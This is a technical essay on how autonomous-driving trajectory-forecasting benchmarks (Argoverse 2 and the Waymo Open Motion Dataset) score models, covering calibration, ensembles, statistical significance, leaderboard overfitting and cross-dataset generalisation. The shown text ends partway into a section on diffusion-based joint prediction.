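Ettinger and colleagues argue that minADE doesn't measure how well a model's confidences are calibrated, whereas mAP does so by design. Confidences are calibrated if they match how often the predicted futures happen. For example, about 30% of the futures that a model gives a confidence of 30% should come true.

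They are right about minADE, which ignores the confidences. They are also right that mAP tests something about confidence, because a confident miss lowers the precision of everything ranked below it. The ranking covers all agents in a bucket, so a model also benefits from recognising which agents are hard to forecast. In the worked example, multiplying agent B's confidences by 0.2 puts both of them below agent A's miss and reduces soft AP from 0.83 to 0.75, although the order of B's modes stays the same.

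But AP depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing all five in the example by ten leaves it at 0.75. The model now gives its best forecast a 9% chance instead of 90%, which would greatly change a planner's decisions. Waymo states in its rules that the scores need not sum to 1 and that only their relative ranking matters, as it already did for the 2021 interaction competition. mAP therefore can't distinguish a calibrated model from an overconfident one that ranks its forecasts in the same order.

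Ettinger and colleagues support this with an experiment that increased the number of modes but didn't vary calibration. In their precision-recall curves for 3-second forecasts, recall rose with the number of modes while the area under the curve shrank. Poor confidences may explain part of the loss in area. But the experiment used the original mAP, which counts a second hit as a false positive, so extra modes could lower the score even if they were accurate and had sensible confidences.

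Researchers still use the word "calibration" for what mAP measures. *Mode-as-Sequence* relies mainly on mAP to assess calibration, and *TrajFlow* (2025) describes a ranking loss, which trains a model to order its modes correctly, as a way to improve calibration. A higher mAP can show that a model ranks its forecasts better, but not that forecasts given a 30% probability are correct 30% of the time.

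### Testing the probabilities themselves

Other measures test calibration more directly. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports the expected calibration error of a model's mode probabilities on AV2. The calculation groups modes by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its modes that were correct, and averages the differences.

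Suppose 100 modes have a confidence of 0.8 and 60 of them are correct, while 300 have a confidence of 0.1 and 45 are correct. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the calibration error, their weighted average, is (100 × 0.20 + 300 × 0.05)/400 = 0.0875. Halving all the confidences raises this error to 0.125 but leaves mAP unchanged.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidences are useful. If "correct" means being the closest of six modes, exactly one mode in six is correct, so a model that assigns every mode a confidence of 1/6 has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidences don't indicate which mode is more likely to be correct. The 2025 study also checks whether the model is more uncertain when its error is larger, by removing the most uncertain forecasts step by step and measuring the error of the rest.

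A likelihood score tests positions and probabilities together. Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, which documents software for a forecasting dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, includes one. In its usual form, the score for one agent is

−log Σ_k p_k exp(−½ Σ_t |f_k(t) − s(t)|²),

where p_k is the confidence in mode k, and f_k(t) and s(t) are its predicted and the recorded positions at time step t. Every mode contributes to the sum, and dropping a rare future can be very costly. If that future happens and every mode with any confidence ends at least 20 metres away, the last position alone adds at least ½ × 20² = 200 to the score. AV2's penalty for the same mistake is 1.

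The drawback of this severity is that a few cars can dominate the average. Even a perfect forecast gets 12.5 added to its score if a tracking error moves the final recorded position by 5 metres. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the statistics library scoringrules, notes that the ranking of competing forecasters generally depends on the scoring rule, and advises choosing one that reflects what makes a forecast good. For a planner, a good forecast would include reasonable probabilities for rare but dangerous futures.

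Knoche and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but training models to predict a full probability distribution. Modes and confidences are chosen for each metric only afterwards, as in their WOMD experiment. When they replaced the distance-based training objective of an existing model, DONUT, with a likelihood-based one, both its minFDE and its soft mAP on WOMD improved. This suggests that better probabilities can also improve benchmark scores.

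The server still scores only the six modes, so a high rank doesn't mean the underlying distribution is accurate. Knoche and colleagues applied the same selection step to QCNet, one of the strong AV2 models. Under distance-based scoring, they found that its predicted distribution didn't match the recorded futures well.

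## Comparing two entries on a leaderboard

MTR v3 won Waymo's standard forecasting competition in 2024 with a soft mAP of 0.4967, ahead of ModeSeq with 0.4737. The lead alone doesn't establish that MTR v3 is the better forecaster, though it may well be. An entry can also rank higher because its developers fitted it to the metric, because the test scenes happened to suit it, or because they had already tried many earlier versions on the same test. Small gains can be worth money, since Waymo offered $10,000 for first place and $5,000 for second in each of its 2025 competitions.

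### Choosing six modes from 64

Many WOMD entries build on MTR, a 2022 model that Shi, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*. MTR forecasts 64 paths for each road user. Each path is based on an "intention point", a typical destination that the developers found by clustering the end points of the training tracks.

WOMD accepts only six paths, so a program picks them by non-maximum suppression (NMS). It keeps the most confident path and discards any other that ends within 2.5 metres of it. It repeats this with the most confident remaining path until it has six.

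Shi and colleagues also trained an end-to-end version, MTR-e2e, which outputs six paths directly. The table shows their results on WOMD's validation set, including two combinations of models.

| Version | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-e2e (six paths) | 0.516 m | 1.040 m | 12.3% | 0.325 |
| MTR (six chosen from 64) | 0.605 m | 1.225 m | 13.7% | 0.416 |
| MTR and MTR-e2e combined | 0.569 m | 1.153 m | 12.4% | 0.432 |
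| Seven variants combined | 0.560 m | 1.130 m | 11.7% | 0.455 |

MTR-e2e does better than MTR on all three metrics that don't use confidence, including a 15% lower minADE, but its mAP is 22% lower. Which entry places higher therefore depends on which metric is used to rank them.

NMS can affect the measures differently. Suppose an entrant is allowed to submit three paths for a car. The model's three most confident paths go straight on and end 40, 41 and 43 metres ahead, with confidences of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. The next most confident path turns left, with a confidence of 0.10. Without NMS, the entrant submits the three straight paths. NMS drops the one that ends at 41 metres, so the entrant submits the left turn in its place.

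If the car ends up 41.2 metres ahead, NMS raises the error of the closest path from 0.2 to 1.2 metres, which is still a hit at 8 seconds, even under WOMD's tightest limits. If the car turns left, NMS changes a miss into a hit.

The two versions of MTR are also trained differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of NMS. Shi and colleagues say MTR's mAP is also higher because each of its 64 paths always represents the same kind of movement, which makes confident scores easier to learn. They list the selection step as a limitation of the method because it can worsen minADE and minFDE.

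*RetroMotion* (2025) keeps all six paths but lowers the confidence of near-duplicates, with a threshold of 1.5 metres for vehicles and 1.2 metres for pedestrians and cyclists, so the distance measures can still use the paths it ranks lower.

### Training only the closest mode

Each training scene has one recorded future. If training moved all six modes towards it, they would converge on the same compromise, such as the point between two roads in the junction example. Developers therefore often use winner-takes-all training, which corrects only the mode closest to the recorded track, so that different modes can specialise in different futures. *Trajectory Mamba* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) uses this method for a model tested on AV2.

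This training rule resembles minADE and minFDE, which also ignore every mode but the closest. A developer who wants a high mAP can use a different rule. *ModeSeq* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that produces its modes one after another. In each training scene, the earliest mode that fell within WOMD's miss limits was corrected, even if a later mode was closer.

ModeSeq and QCNet are useful to compare because they use the same kind of scene encoder. On WOMD's validation set, ModeSeq had the higher soft mAP (0.456 against 0.451) and the lower miss rate (12.1% against 12.5%), but QCNet had the lower minFDE (1.02 metres against 1.07).

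A later version, *Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), adds a training penalty that applies unless the matching mode's score exceeds the other modes' scores by at least 0.1. The penalty trains the model to put its modes in the right order, which is the only property of the confidences that mAP measures.

Training for WOMD's miss limits is legitimate, and it is sensible if those limits reflect what a planner needs. But a developer who used a different training rule for good reasons will rank lower, even if they understand traffic just as well.

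### Combining several models

An ensemble pools the forecasts of several trained models. If seven models each predict six paths for a road user, the ensemble has 42 paths, which non-maximum suppression (NMS) or a similar step reduces to six.

Shi, Shi and Jiang (2024), in *MTR v3*, give enough detail to separate the effect of the ensemble from that of the new design. On the validation set, the previous model, MTR++, had an mAP of 0.438. A single copy of MTR v3 reached 0.459 and the ensemble 0.488. The ensemble therefore added more (0.028) than the new design (0.021). More than half of the ensemble's gain came from cyclists, whose mAP rose from 0.379 to 0.430, while pedestrian mAP rose by only 0.003.

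The gain looks larger in their summary, which compares the single model's 0.4593 with the ensemble's test score of 0.4967 and labels both soft mAP. Their results table lists 0.4593 as ordinary mAP, which is never higher than soft mAP for the same forecasts.

The runner-up, ModeSeq, was also an ensemble. MTR v3 led it by 0.009 mAP when both were single models on the validation set, and by 0.019 when both were ensembles on the test set, so roughly half of the lead appeared only after both teams had combined models. MTR v3 also uses lidar data, which can show vegetation and buildings missing from the map, so part of its lead may come from this extra information.

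An entry lower on the same leaderboard is an even clearer case. *RMP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a model designed to cope with gaps in the observed tracks. The model had the ninth-highest soft mAP on its own (0.457) and the third-highest as an ensemble (0.473).

Zhou and colleagues' ensemble merges paths from different models if they lie close together. They started with WOMD's miss limits as the merging distances. Larger distances raised soft mAP but substantially worsened the miss rate, minADE and minFDE. They still multiplied the distances by 1.5 for vehicles and 1.4 for pedestrians and cyclists, writing, "Since this is a competition, we overfitted Soft mAP". The ensemble's minFDE was 1.18 metres on the test set, compared with 1.07 metres for the single model on the validation set.

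*RetroMotion* made a similar trade-off in the interactive competition. Choosing a different model for each type of road user raised its test mAP from 0.240 to 0.252 but worsened its minFDE from 1.96 to 2.09 metres. *RedMotion* (2023) notes that competing ensembles had a higher mAP than its single model but comparable distance errors.

Ensembles don't always score better than single models. Wilson and colleagues report that on the December 2022 AV2 leaderboard, GANet's ensemble had a slightly worse brier-minFDE (1.98) than its single model (1.96). *Parallel ModeSeq*, a single model, won Waymo's 2025 interactive competition with a soft mAP of 0.298. The two ensembles that Zhou and colleagues list scored 0.257 and 0.256.

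A leaderboard also doesn't show how long an ensemble takes to run. *RetroMotion* takes about 60 milliseconds per forecast on a workstation graphics card. Seven such models running in turn would take about 0.42 seconds, during which a car at 12 metres per second travels about 5 metres.

### How much the choice of test scenes matters

Suppose a model would miss 15% of all the scenes that Argo AI's search could have selected. On a random sample of n = 24,984 scenes, the size of AV2's test split, the measured miss rate will differ slightly from 15%. Its standard error, the typical size of this difference, is

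√(0.15 × 0.85 / 24,984) = 0.0023,

or 0.23 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a miss rate between 14.6% and 15.4%.

Some differences on the December 2022 leaderboard are too large to be explained by this kind of luck. GANet had a miss rate of 17% and BANet 19%. Even if the gap before rounding was only one point, it would be about three times the standard error of the difference between two independent results.

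BANet's lead in the ranking metric is harder to judge because the leaderboard doesn't show how much the score varies from scene to scene, which is needed to calculate the standard error. BANet's brier-minFDE was 0.03 lower than QML's. If the standard deviation were 2 metres, each average would have a standard error of 2/√24,984 = 0.013, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of 0.018. The lead would be 1.7 times that standard error, which would be weak evidence that BANet is better.

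Error margins on WOMD should be wider than its number of scenarios suggests, because Waymo cut the roughly 44,000 test scenes reported in the MTR paper from only about 15,500 segments. Three overlapping scenarios from one traffic jam, with up to eight scored agents in each, can give 24 results, but those results are not independent.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of forecasts per segment and r is the correlation between their errors. With 12 forecasts per segment and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the standard error is 1.45 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

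The standard error of Soft mAP has no equally simple formula, but a researcher can estimate it by resampling. They draw whole segments at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, and then recalculate the score. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which segments were in the test. Drawing single scenarios instead would understate the spread.

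Rare manoeuvres add sampling noise to the overall score. If a bucket holds only 50 vehicles making a left U-turn, and the model's predictions count as hits for about half of them, the hit rate has a standard error of 0.07. The overall score averages AP over eight buckets and three types of road user, so if AP varies by a similar amount, this bucket alone shifts the score by about 0.07/24 = 0.003. Third and fourth place on Waymo's leaderboard were 0.003 apart in 2024.

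### Comparing entries scene by scene

The server tests both entries on the same scenes, but these calculations treat the entries as if they had been tested on different ones. A car that brakes without warning, for example, is likely to raise both models' errors. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by taking the difference between the models' errors in each scene and averaging those differences.

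In the brier-minFDE example, suppose the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8. The difference per scene then has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2 × 0.2) = 1.26 metres, and its average has a standard error of 0.008. The same lead of 0.03 is now almost four standard errors, which would be strong evidence.

A paired comparison of miss rates depends only on the scenes where one model hits and the other misses. Suppose model A misses 3,748 AV2 scenes (15.0%) and model B misses 3,648 (14.6%). Either column of this table could produce those leaderboard figures.

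| Number of scenes | Mostly the same misses | Often different misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both models miss | 3,198 | 1,748 |
| Only A misses | 550 | 2,000 |
| Only B misses | 450 | 1,900 |
| Standard error of the difference | √1,000 = 32 | √3,900 = 62 |
| Difference in standard errors | 3.2 | 1.6 |

B is very probably better in the first case, but in the second its lead could easily be luck. To tell which case applies, a researcher needs both models' results for every scene. Since the AV2 test futures are now public, anyone with both sets of forecasts can make this comparison. Outsiders can make the comparison for WOMD only on the validation set.

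### Variation between training runs

Even a perfect paired test compares only two finished models. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the scenes in random order, so a developer who trains the same design twice gets two models with slightly different scores. Showing that one design is better than another also requires accounting for this variation.

Zhou and colleagues list one result each for ModeSeq and QCNet, and the two differ by 0.0054 in soft mAP. Suppose each design's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.004. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.004 × √2 = 0.0057, so two runs of the same design could easily differ by 0.0054. With five runs of each design, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores would fall to 0.0025, and the same gap would be stronger evidence that one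 design is better.

A team with more computing power can use this variation to rank higher. On average, the best of five runs is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 0.005 in this example. If the team correctly identifies that run on the validation set, it submits a model that forecasts slightly better, even though its design is no better than that of a rival who had enough computing power for only one run.

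### Testing many models on the same scenes

A test set can also become less reliable with repeated use. Wilson and colleagues count more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams to three competitions on the first Argoverse. With so many submissions, some will score well by luck, and those entries are more likely to end up at the top.

Suppose k models are fixed before anyone sees a test score. For one model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than e to 2exp(−2ne²). The chance that at least one of the k models is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this product equal to a small probability d and solving for e gives

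e = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n)).

With d = 0.05 and AV2's 24,984 test scenarios, the limit is 0.9 percentage points for one model and 1.5 points for 2,700 models. For 2.7 million models it is only 1.9 points, because k, the number of models, appears inside a logarithm. The formula assumes independent scenes and works for the miss rate because each scene counts as 0 or 1. It doesn't cover minFDE, which can be arbitrarily large.

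These are worst-case limits. If all 2,700 models had a true miss rate of 15% and their measured rates varied independently by chance, the best would score about 14.2% on average. Real entries resemble each other, so chance would create smaller differences between their scores.

### When each score guides the next attempt

The formula fails if entrants use their scores to choose what to submit next. For example, a hypothetical test could have two possible outcomes, left and right, for each of AV2's 24,984 scenes, and allow 100 submissions, as AV2's rules did. An entrant who knows nothing about traffic could guess at random in the first 99. Each submission would get about 50% right, with a standard error of 0.32 percentage points.

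The entrant then reverses every guess in the submissions that scored below 50%, so all 99 beat chance on this test set, by 0.25 points on average. The last submission takes a majority vote of the 99 in each scene. It will get about 52.0% right, although its accuracy on new scenes would still be 50%.

For 100 models fixed in advance, the formula gives a limit of 1.3 points. The vote's gain exceeds this limit because the entrant used information about the test answers to build the last model. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 400 submissions would yield about 4 points.

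*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) studies how an organiser can limit this. The basic method is the Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt (2015). The server displays a new score, rounded to a fixed step, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by at least that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

With a step of one percentage point, a random submission in the example would have to get 51% right to change the displayed score. That is more than three standard errors above 50%, so nearly all 99 submissions would get the same score and the entrant would not know which guesses to reverse. But the server would also hide real improvements smaller than the step.

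The Ladder works because it only tracks the best model so far, which is easier than reporting every score accurately. *Climbing a shaky ladder* explains that this is often enough. For n test scenes, the Ladder's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), and Hardt's randomised version improves this to 1/n^0.4. Ignoring constant factors, these rates give errors of 0.034 and 0.017 for a test set of AV2's size.

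AV2 and WOMD relied on submission limits, which move much of the repeated testing to the validation set. In the MTR paper, for example, Shi and colleagues submitted only their default single model and their competition ensemble to the test server, and compared the other versions on validation scenes.

The results allow a rough check for overfitting to the validation scenes. The single model's mAP was 0.416 on the validation set and 0.413 on the test set, and the seven-variant ensemble's fell from 0.455 to 0.449. Such small drops suggest little overfitting to the validation set, unless the test scenes happen to be easier.

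Entrants also learn from each other's scores. *MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended the previous year's winning model and reused its ensemble strategy, and MTR v3 extended MTR++. Even a team that submits only once may be using ideas that earlier teams kept because they scored well on the same test set.

### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

In practice, this kind of overfitting has often been small. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a long-used image-recognition benchmark, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If the later models had mainly been fitted to the old test, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new one. Small differences in how the researchers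 selected the images are a more likely cause of the drop.

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, shows entrants a public score throughout a competition but decides the final ranking on separate test data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

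Unlike the entrant in the coin-guessing example, real entrants mostly submit models that they expect to work on new data. It is therefore reasonable to expect only mild overfitting on AV2 and WOMD too. But the same check isn't possible there, because each benchmark ranks its entries on a single test set and has no second hidden one. Even mild overfitting could matter when the scores of neighbouring entries differ by a few thousandths.

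### Progress since 2020

After minFDE on the first Argoverse levelled off in early 2020, a growing number and variety of methods came close to the best score. If many teams had been fitting their models to the test scenes, the error should have kept falling. The plateau is only weak evidence against overfitting, because later competitions ranked entries by other metrics.

On AV2, the combined MTR++ models have a brier-minFDE of 1.88, only slightly better than BANet's 1.92 from December 2022. Distance error (minFDE) has fallen further, from 1.34 metres for GANet in 2022 to 1.07 metres for *FutureNet-LOF*, a 20% drop that is far too large to be sampling error.

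The table shows test results from WOMD's two competitions. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the MTR paper. *MTR-A* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the ensemble that won in 2022.

| Competition | Year | Entry | mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2022 | MTR-A, winner | 0.449 | 11.6% | 1.13 m |
| Standard | 2024 | MTR v3, winner | 0.486 | 11.0% | 1.11 m |
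| Interactive | 2021 | Waymo's baseline | 0.052 | 77.5% | 5.03 m |
| Interactive | 2022 | MTR | 0.204 | 44.1% | 2.06 m |
| Interactive | 2025 | Parallel ModeSeq, winner | 0.295 | 37.8% | 1.69 m |

In the standard competition, mAP rose by 8% between 2022 and 2024, while minFDE fell by only 2%. Waymo's 2024 change to the buckets could explain a small part of the rise in mAP. Lower distance errors may have been possible, because MTR-e2e already had a minFDE of 1.04 metres on the validation set in 2022, lower than either winner's test result. Its developers had no reason to enter it alone in a competition that rewards precision scores.

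Interactive forecasting improved more, and on every measure. Even there, much of the recent progress is in the confidence scores. *RetroMotion* lists a minFDE of 1.68 metres and an mAP of 0.235 for QCNeXt, a 2023 model. The 2025 winner had almost the same minFDE but a much higher mAP.

Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, so the table has no winner for that year. Among the existing results in Knoche and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the lowest miss rate on the standard test was 10.8%, slightly below MTR v3's 11.0% in 2024. Only their own model had a clearly lower miss rate, when they chose its end points to maximise hits, and its minFDE was then worse than the 2022 winner's.

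## Testing a model on the other dataset

A model's lead on a leaderboard can be far too large to be chance, yet it may hold only for scenes that one company recorded and selected. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether such leads carry over to the other dataset by training models on AV2 and running them on WOMD without further training.

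Withheld test scenes share sensors, map format, processing, cities and selection rules with the training scenes, so a model can raise its test score by learning any of these. Yao and colleagues therefore treat every competition score as in-distribution, however well the organisers hide the answers.

The maps differ considerably between the two datasets. AV2 stores a straight piece of lane as two end points, while WOMD stores many points along it. WOMD's lane segments are also longer and more curved. When a model trained on AV2 is tested on WOMD, even ordinary roads are represented in a way that was not in its training data.

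### Making the two datasets comparable

An AV2 model can't run on WOMD as it stands, because it expects five seconds of history and WOMD provides about one. Yao and colleagues converted both datasets to a common task, a step they call homogenisation:

1. **History.** Models receive 5 seconds of observed motion on both datasets. On WOMD, this moves the start of the forecast from 1.1 to 5 seconds into the scenario.
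2. **Forecast.** A WOMD scenario lasts 9.1 seconds, which leaves 4.1 seconds to predict. Models trained on AV2 still learn to forecast 6 seconds, but only the first 4.1 count in the comparison.
3. **Map.** Models receive lane centre lines and pedestrian crossings. WOMD has no boundaries for lanes inside junctions and doesn't label those lanes, so the researchers removed lane boundaries and junction labels from both datasets.
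4. **Focal agent.** The researchers kept AV2's focal agents. From WOMD's list of up to eight, they took the first agent that was fully observed and wasn't the recording car, as is always true of AV2's focal agents. The list has no particular order, so this amounts to a random choice.
5. **Splits.** Both companies were withholding their test futures in 2024, so the researchers used the validation splits for scoring.

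The training set had 199,908 AV2 scenarios, the in-distribution test had 24,988, and the out-of-distribution test had 42,465 WOMD scenarios. The WOMD count excludes the roughly 4% of validation scenarios that had no suitable focal agent. The researchers trained on AV2, the smaller dataset, so that a good result would be easier to credit to a model's design than to the amount of training data.

The later start makes WOMD easier. Waymo preferred agents that turn or change speed after the first second, and with five seconds of history some of that behaviour is already over when the forecast begins. In the dissertation that extends this work, Yao measured the effect by comparing each agent's movement over 4.1 seconds with what constant velocity would give:

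d = (movement ahead, movement sideways) / (4.1 × initial speed).

A car that keeps moving at 10 metres per second covers 41 metres in 4.1 seconds and has d = (1, 0). If it brakes and covers only 20.5 metres in that time, d is (0.5, 0). On WOMD, the values of d are spread more widely around (1, 0) when the forecast starts at 1.1 seconds than when it starts at 5 seconds.

### QCNet, Forecast-MAE and EP

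The researchers compare three models. QCNet has 7.6 million parameters and Forecast-MAE has 1.9 million, and both take in and return lists of positions. Their own model, EP ("Everything Polynomial"), has about 0.35 million parameters and represents tracks and lanes as polynomial curves.

A polynomial of degree 5 has six coefficients for each coordinate, so 12 numbers replace the 50 positions in an AV2 history. EP predicts an agent's position, velocity and acceleration 3 and 6 seconds ahead. Together with the current position, these values give seven conditions per coordinate, exactly enough to determine a curve of degree 6. Such a curve can't jitter from one time step to the next, and it is less able to reproduce the quirks of a particular tracking system.

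Yao found that representing tracks as curves loses little detail. Curves of degree 6 fitted eight-second vehicle tracks in WOMD with an average error of 3.7 centimetres lengthwise and 1.6 centimetres sideways.

The designs also differ in how they learn from unscored agents. A developer who trains on focal agents alone discards most of the recorded motion. Forecast-MAE represents the whole scene relative to the focal agent's position and predicts six possible paths for that agent, but only one for each of the others. It also gives the focal agent's error more weight in training. QCNet represents the scene separately relative to each agent's position, predicts six possible paths for all of them and gives every agent's error equal weight.

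EP comes in both forms. EP-F follows Forecast-MAE's approach and EP-Q follows QCNet's.

EP did not look promising on AV2's own leaderboard. EP-F had a minFDE of 1.53 metres on the official six-second test, slightly worse than the 1.51 metres of THOMAS, the least accurate of the five December 2022 entries compared earlier. EP-Q did worse still, at 1.68 metres.

### How the ranking changed on WOMD

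The table gives minFDE at 4.1 seconds for models trained on the converted AV2 data, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | K = 1, on AV2 | K = 1, on WOMD | K = 6, on AV2 | K = 6, on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.301 m (1) | 3.368 m (2) | 0.701 m (1) | 1.016 m (1) |
| Forecast-MAE | 2.459 m (2) | 4.336 m (4) | 0.792 m (2) | 1.537 m (4) |
| EP-F | 2.555 m (3) | 3.453 m (3) | 0.865 m (3) | 1.379 m (3) |
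| EP-Q | 2.830 m (4) | 2.938 m (1) | 0.922 m (4) | 1.150 m (2) |

With one mode, EP-Q goes from last place on AV2 to first on WOMD. Its error grows by 0.11 metres, while QCNet's grows by 1.07 metres and Forecast-MAE's by 1.88. Of the six possible pairs among the four models, four change order.

With six modes, QCNet stays first, but three pairs still change order because Forecast-MAE drops from second to last and EP-Q overtakes EP-F. Whether the AV2 winner also wins on WOMD therefore depends on the metric. On unfamiliar scenes, EP-Q was better at giving its highest confidence to a good path, but QCNet's sets of six paths still covered the outcomes better. The six-mode result is closer to what a leaderboard would show, because both competitions rank models on six-mode metrics.

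The choice of scenes can't explain EP-Q's lead of 0.43 metres over QCNet at K = 1. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 4 metres, the difference between two independent averages over 42,465 scenes has a standard error of 0.027 metres. The lead is 16 times as large. WOMD's scenarios overlap, but even if every three counted as one, the lead would still be nine standard errors. This calculation doesn't cover variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from the single result the researchers list for each model.

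### Which design choices helped

Yao and colleagues also trained each design on focal agents alone. The table shows what adding the unscored agents did to minFDE on WOMD.

| Model | Forecast for unscored agents | K = 1: focal only | K = 1: all agents | K = 6: focal only | K = 6: all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | six modes each | 4.321 m | 3.368 m | 1.376 m | 1.016 m |
| EP-Q | six modes each | 3.563 m | 2.938 m | 1.409 m | 1.150 m |
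| Forecast-MAE | one path each | 4.374 m | 4.336 m | 1.562 m | 1.537 m |
| EP-F | one path each | 3.563 m | 3.453 m | 1.409 m | 1.379 m |

Treating all agents alike cut the error by 18% to 26%, whereas giving the unscored agents a single path cut it by 3% at most. A plausible reason is that a model trained mainly on focal agents learns the kinds of driving AV2's search program selected, while the other tracks include more ordinary driving. EP's results on AV2 fit this explanation, because equal treatment worsened its one-mode minFDE there from 2.62 to 2.83 metres. But QCNet improved on AV2 as well, so the additional training data itself probably helped. EP's comparison also includes a change in how the model represents positions, since the version trained only on focal agents uses EP-F's layout.

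The evidence for polynomials is more mixed. Among the models trained on focal agents alone, EP was much better than QCNet on WOMD with one mode (3.56 metres against 4.32) but slightly worse with six (1.41 against 1.38).

EP's small size could also have helped by leaving it less capacity to memorise AV2. To check, the researchers shrank QCNet to 413,000 parameters and Forecast-MAE to 313,000. The full-size QCNet had done better than EP-Q on WOMD with six modes, but the small version did worse. QCNet's extra parameters therefore improved its forecasts on unfamiliar data too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models transfer badly because they overfit.

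Another experiment enlarged the training set with mirrored scenes, a common technique that turns every left turn into a right turn. For EP-F, adding mirrored scenes reduced minFDE with one mode from 2.56 to 2.50 metres on AV2 but raised it from 3.45 to 3.53 metres on WOMD. A developer who looked only at AV2 scores would have kept the mirrored scenes.

Yao and colleagues conclude that unsuitable additions to the training data can harm generalisation. Mirroring American streets puts traffic on the left, which neither WOMD nor AV2 contains. This might explain why mirroring hurt results on WOMD, but it can't explain why it helped on AV2. The loss on WOMD is about 2%, small enough that a second training run might reverse it.

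### A fairer measure of what each model lost

Yao and colleagues measured robustness by how much a model's error rises from AV2 to WOMD. That rise reflects both the model's unfamiliarity with WOMD and any difference in difficulty between the two datasets' scenes. EP-Q's average error with one mode fell slightly, from 1.16 to 1.14 metres. Unfamiliarity can't make a model more accurate, so the converted WOMD scenes must be easier for EP-Q in some respect.

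The dissertation also lets us separate the two effects. The researchers trained all the models on WOMD as well, for an experiment in the opposite direction, from WOMD to AV2, and Yao lists the scores of these WOMD-trained models on the same 42,465 WOMD scenes. The next table compares minFDE on those scenes after training on each dataset.

| Model | K = 1: AV2-trained | K = 1: WOMD-trained | Extra error | K = 6: AV2-trained | K = 6: WOMD-trained | Extra error |
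|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 3.368 m | 2.182 m | 54% | 1.016 m | 0.700 m | 45% |
| Forecast-MAE | 4.336 m | 2.318 m | 87% | 1.537 m | 0.829 m | 85% |
| EP-F | 3.453 m | 2.156 m | 60% | 1.379 m | 0.821 m | 68% |
| EP-Q | 2.938 m | 2.155 m | 36% | 1.150 m | 0.802 m | 43% |

With one mode, EP-Q lost 4% by the original measure and 36% when compared with a version of itself trained on WOMD, still the smallest loss of the four. With six modes, EP-Q's robustness advantage over QCNet nearly disappears. EP-Q lost 25% and QCNet 45% by the original measure, compared with 43% and 45% by the new one.

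The WOMD-trained versions are an imperfect baseline. They were trained on 472,235 scenes, more than twice as many as the AV2 versions, and to forecast 4.1 seconds ahead instead of 6. QCNet also ran out of memory on WOMD's detailed maps, so its input was limited to the 50 agents and 150 map elements nearest the focal agent. Some of the extra error in the table therefore comes from differences in training, but each comparison uses the same scenes.

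### How much weight the study can bear

Three designs are too few to show how often rankings change between datasets, and the researchers developed one of the three themselves. According to the dissertation, Yao ran all the EP models, and co-author Shengchao Yan ran QCNet and Forecast-MAE. They used the settings each model's developers had published for AV2, which were not necessarily the best for the reduced inputs.

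The reduced inputs themselves seem to have done little harm. On AV2's test set, removing the lane boundaries and junction labels barely changed QCNet's errors, and Forecast-MAE's errors stayed the same because it never used those details.

EP also has a less obvious advantage in how it prepares its inputs. It turns each observed track into a curve using a filter that requires an estimate of the noise in the positions, and Yao describes estimating that noise separately for each dataset. If the WOMD test used WOMD's own estimates, EP's inputs were adjusted to the new dataset in a way that QCNet's and Forecast-MAE's were not. This would be fair, since a company moving a model to new sensors could make the same adjustment, but the test would then have measured the filter as well as the forecasting model. EP also splits WOMD's long lanes until each piece fits a simple curve to within 0.1 metres,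 which makes the lanes more like AV2's.

The study reports only distance errors, so it can't show whether a model's confidence scores remain useful on another dataset. Both benchmarks rank entries partly by those scores.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by instead cutting AV2 scenarios, which are long enough, to WOMD's format. The developer could then test a model trained on the cut scenarios on WOMD's original task, including the behaviour that Waymo selected for. If the competition rules allowed it, the developer could also upload the forecasts to Waymo's server.

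### Forecasting whole scenes on the other dataset

The dissertation also tests joint prediction, in a way that better isolates the effect of polynomials. Yao built EP-Diffuser, a diffusion model that starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until they describe a future for every agent in the scene. A second version, Seq-Diffuser, has nearly the same architecture and identical training settings but uses lists of positions instead of polynomials.

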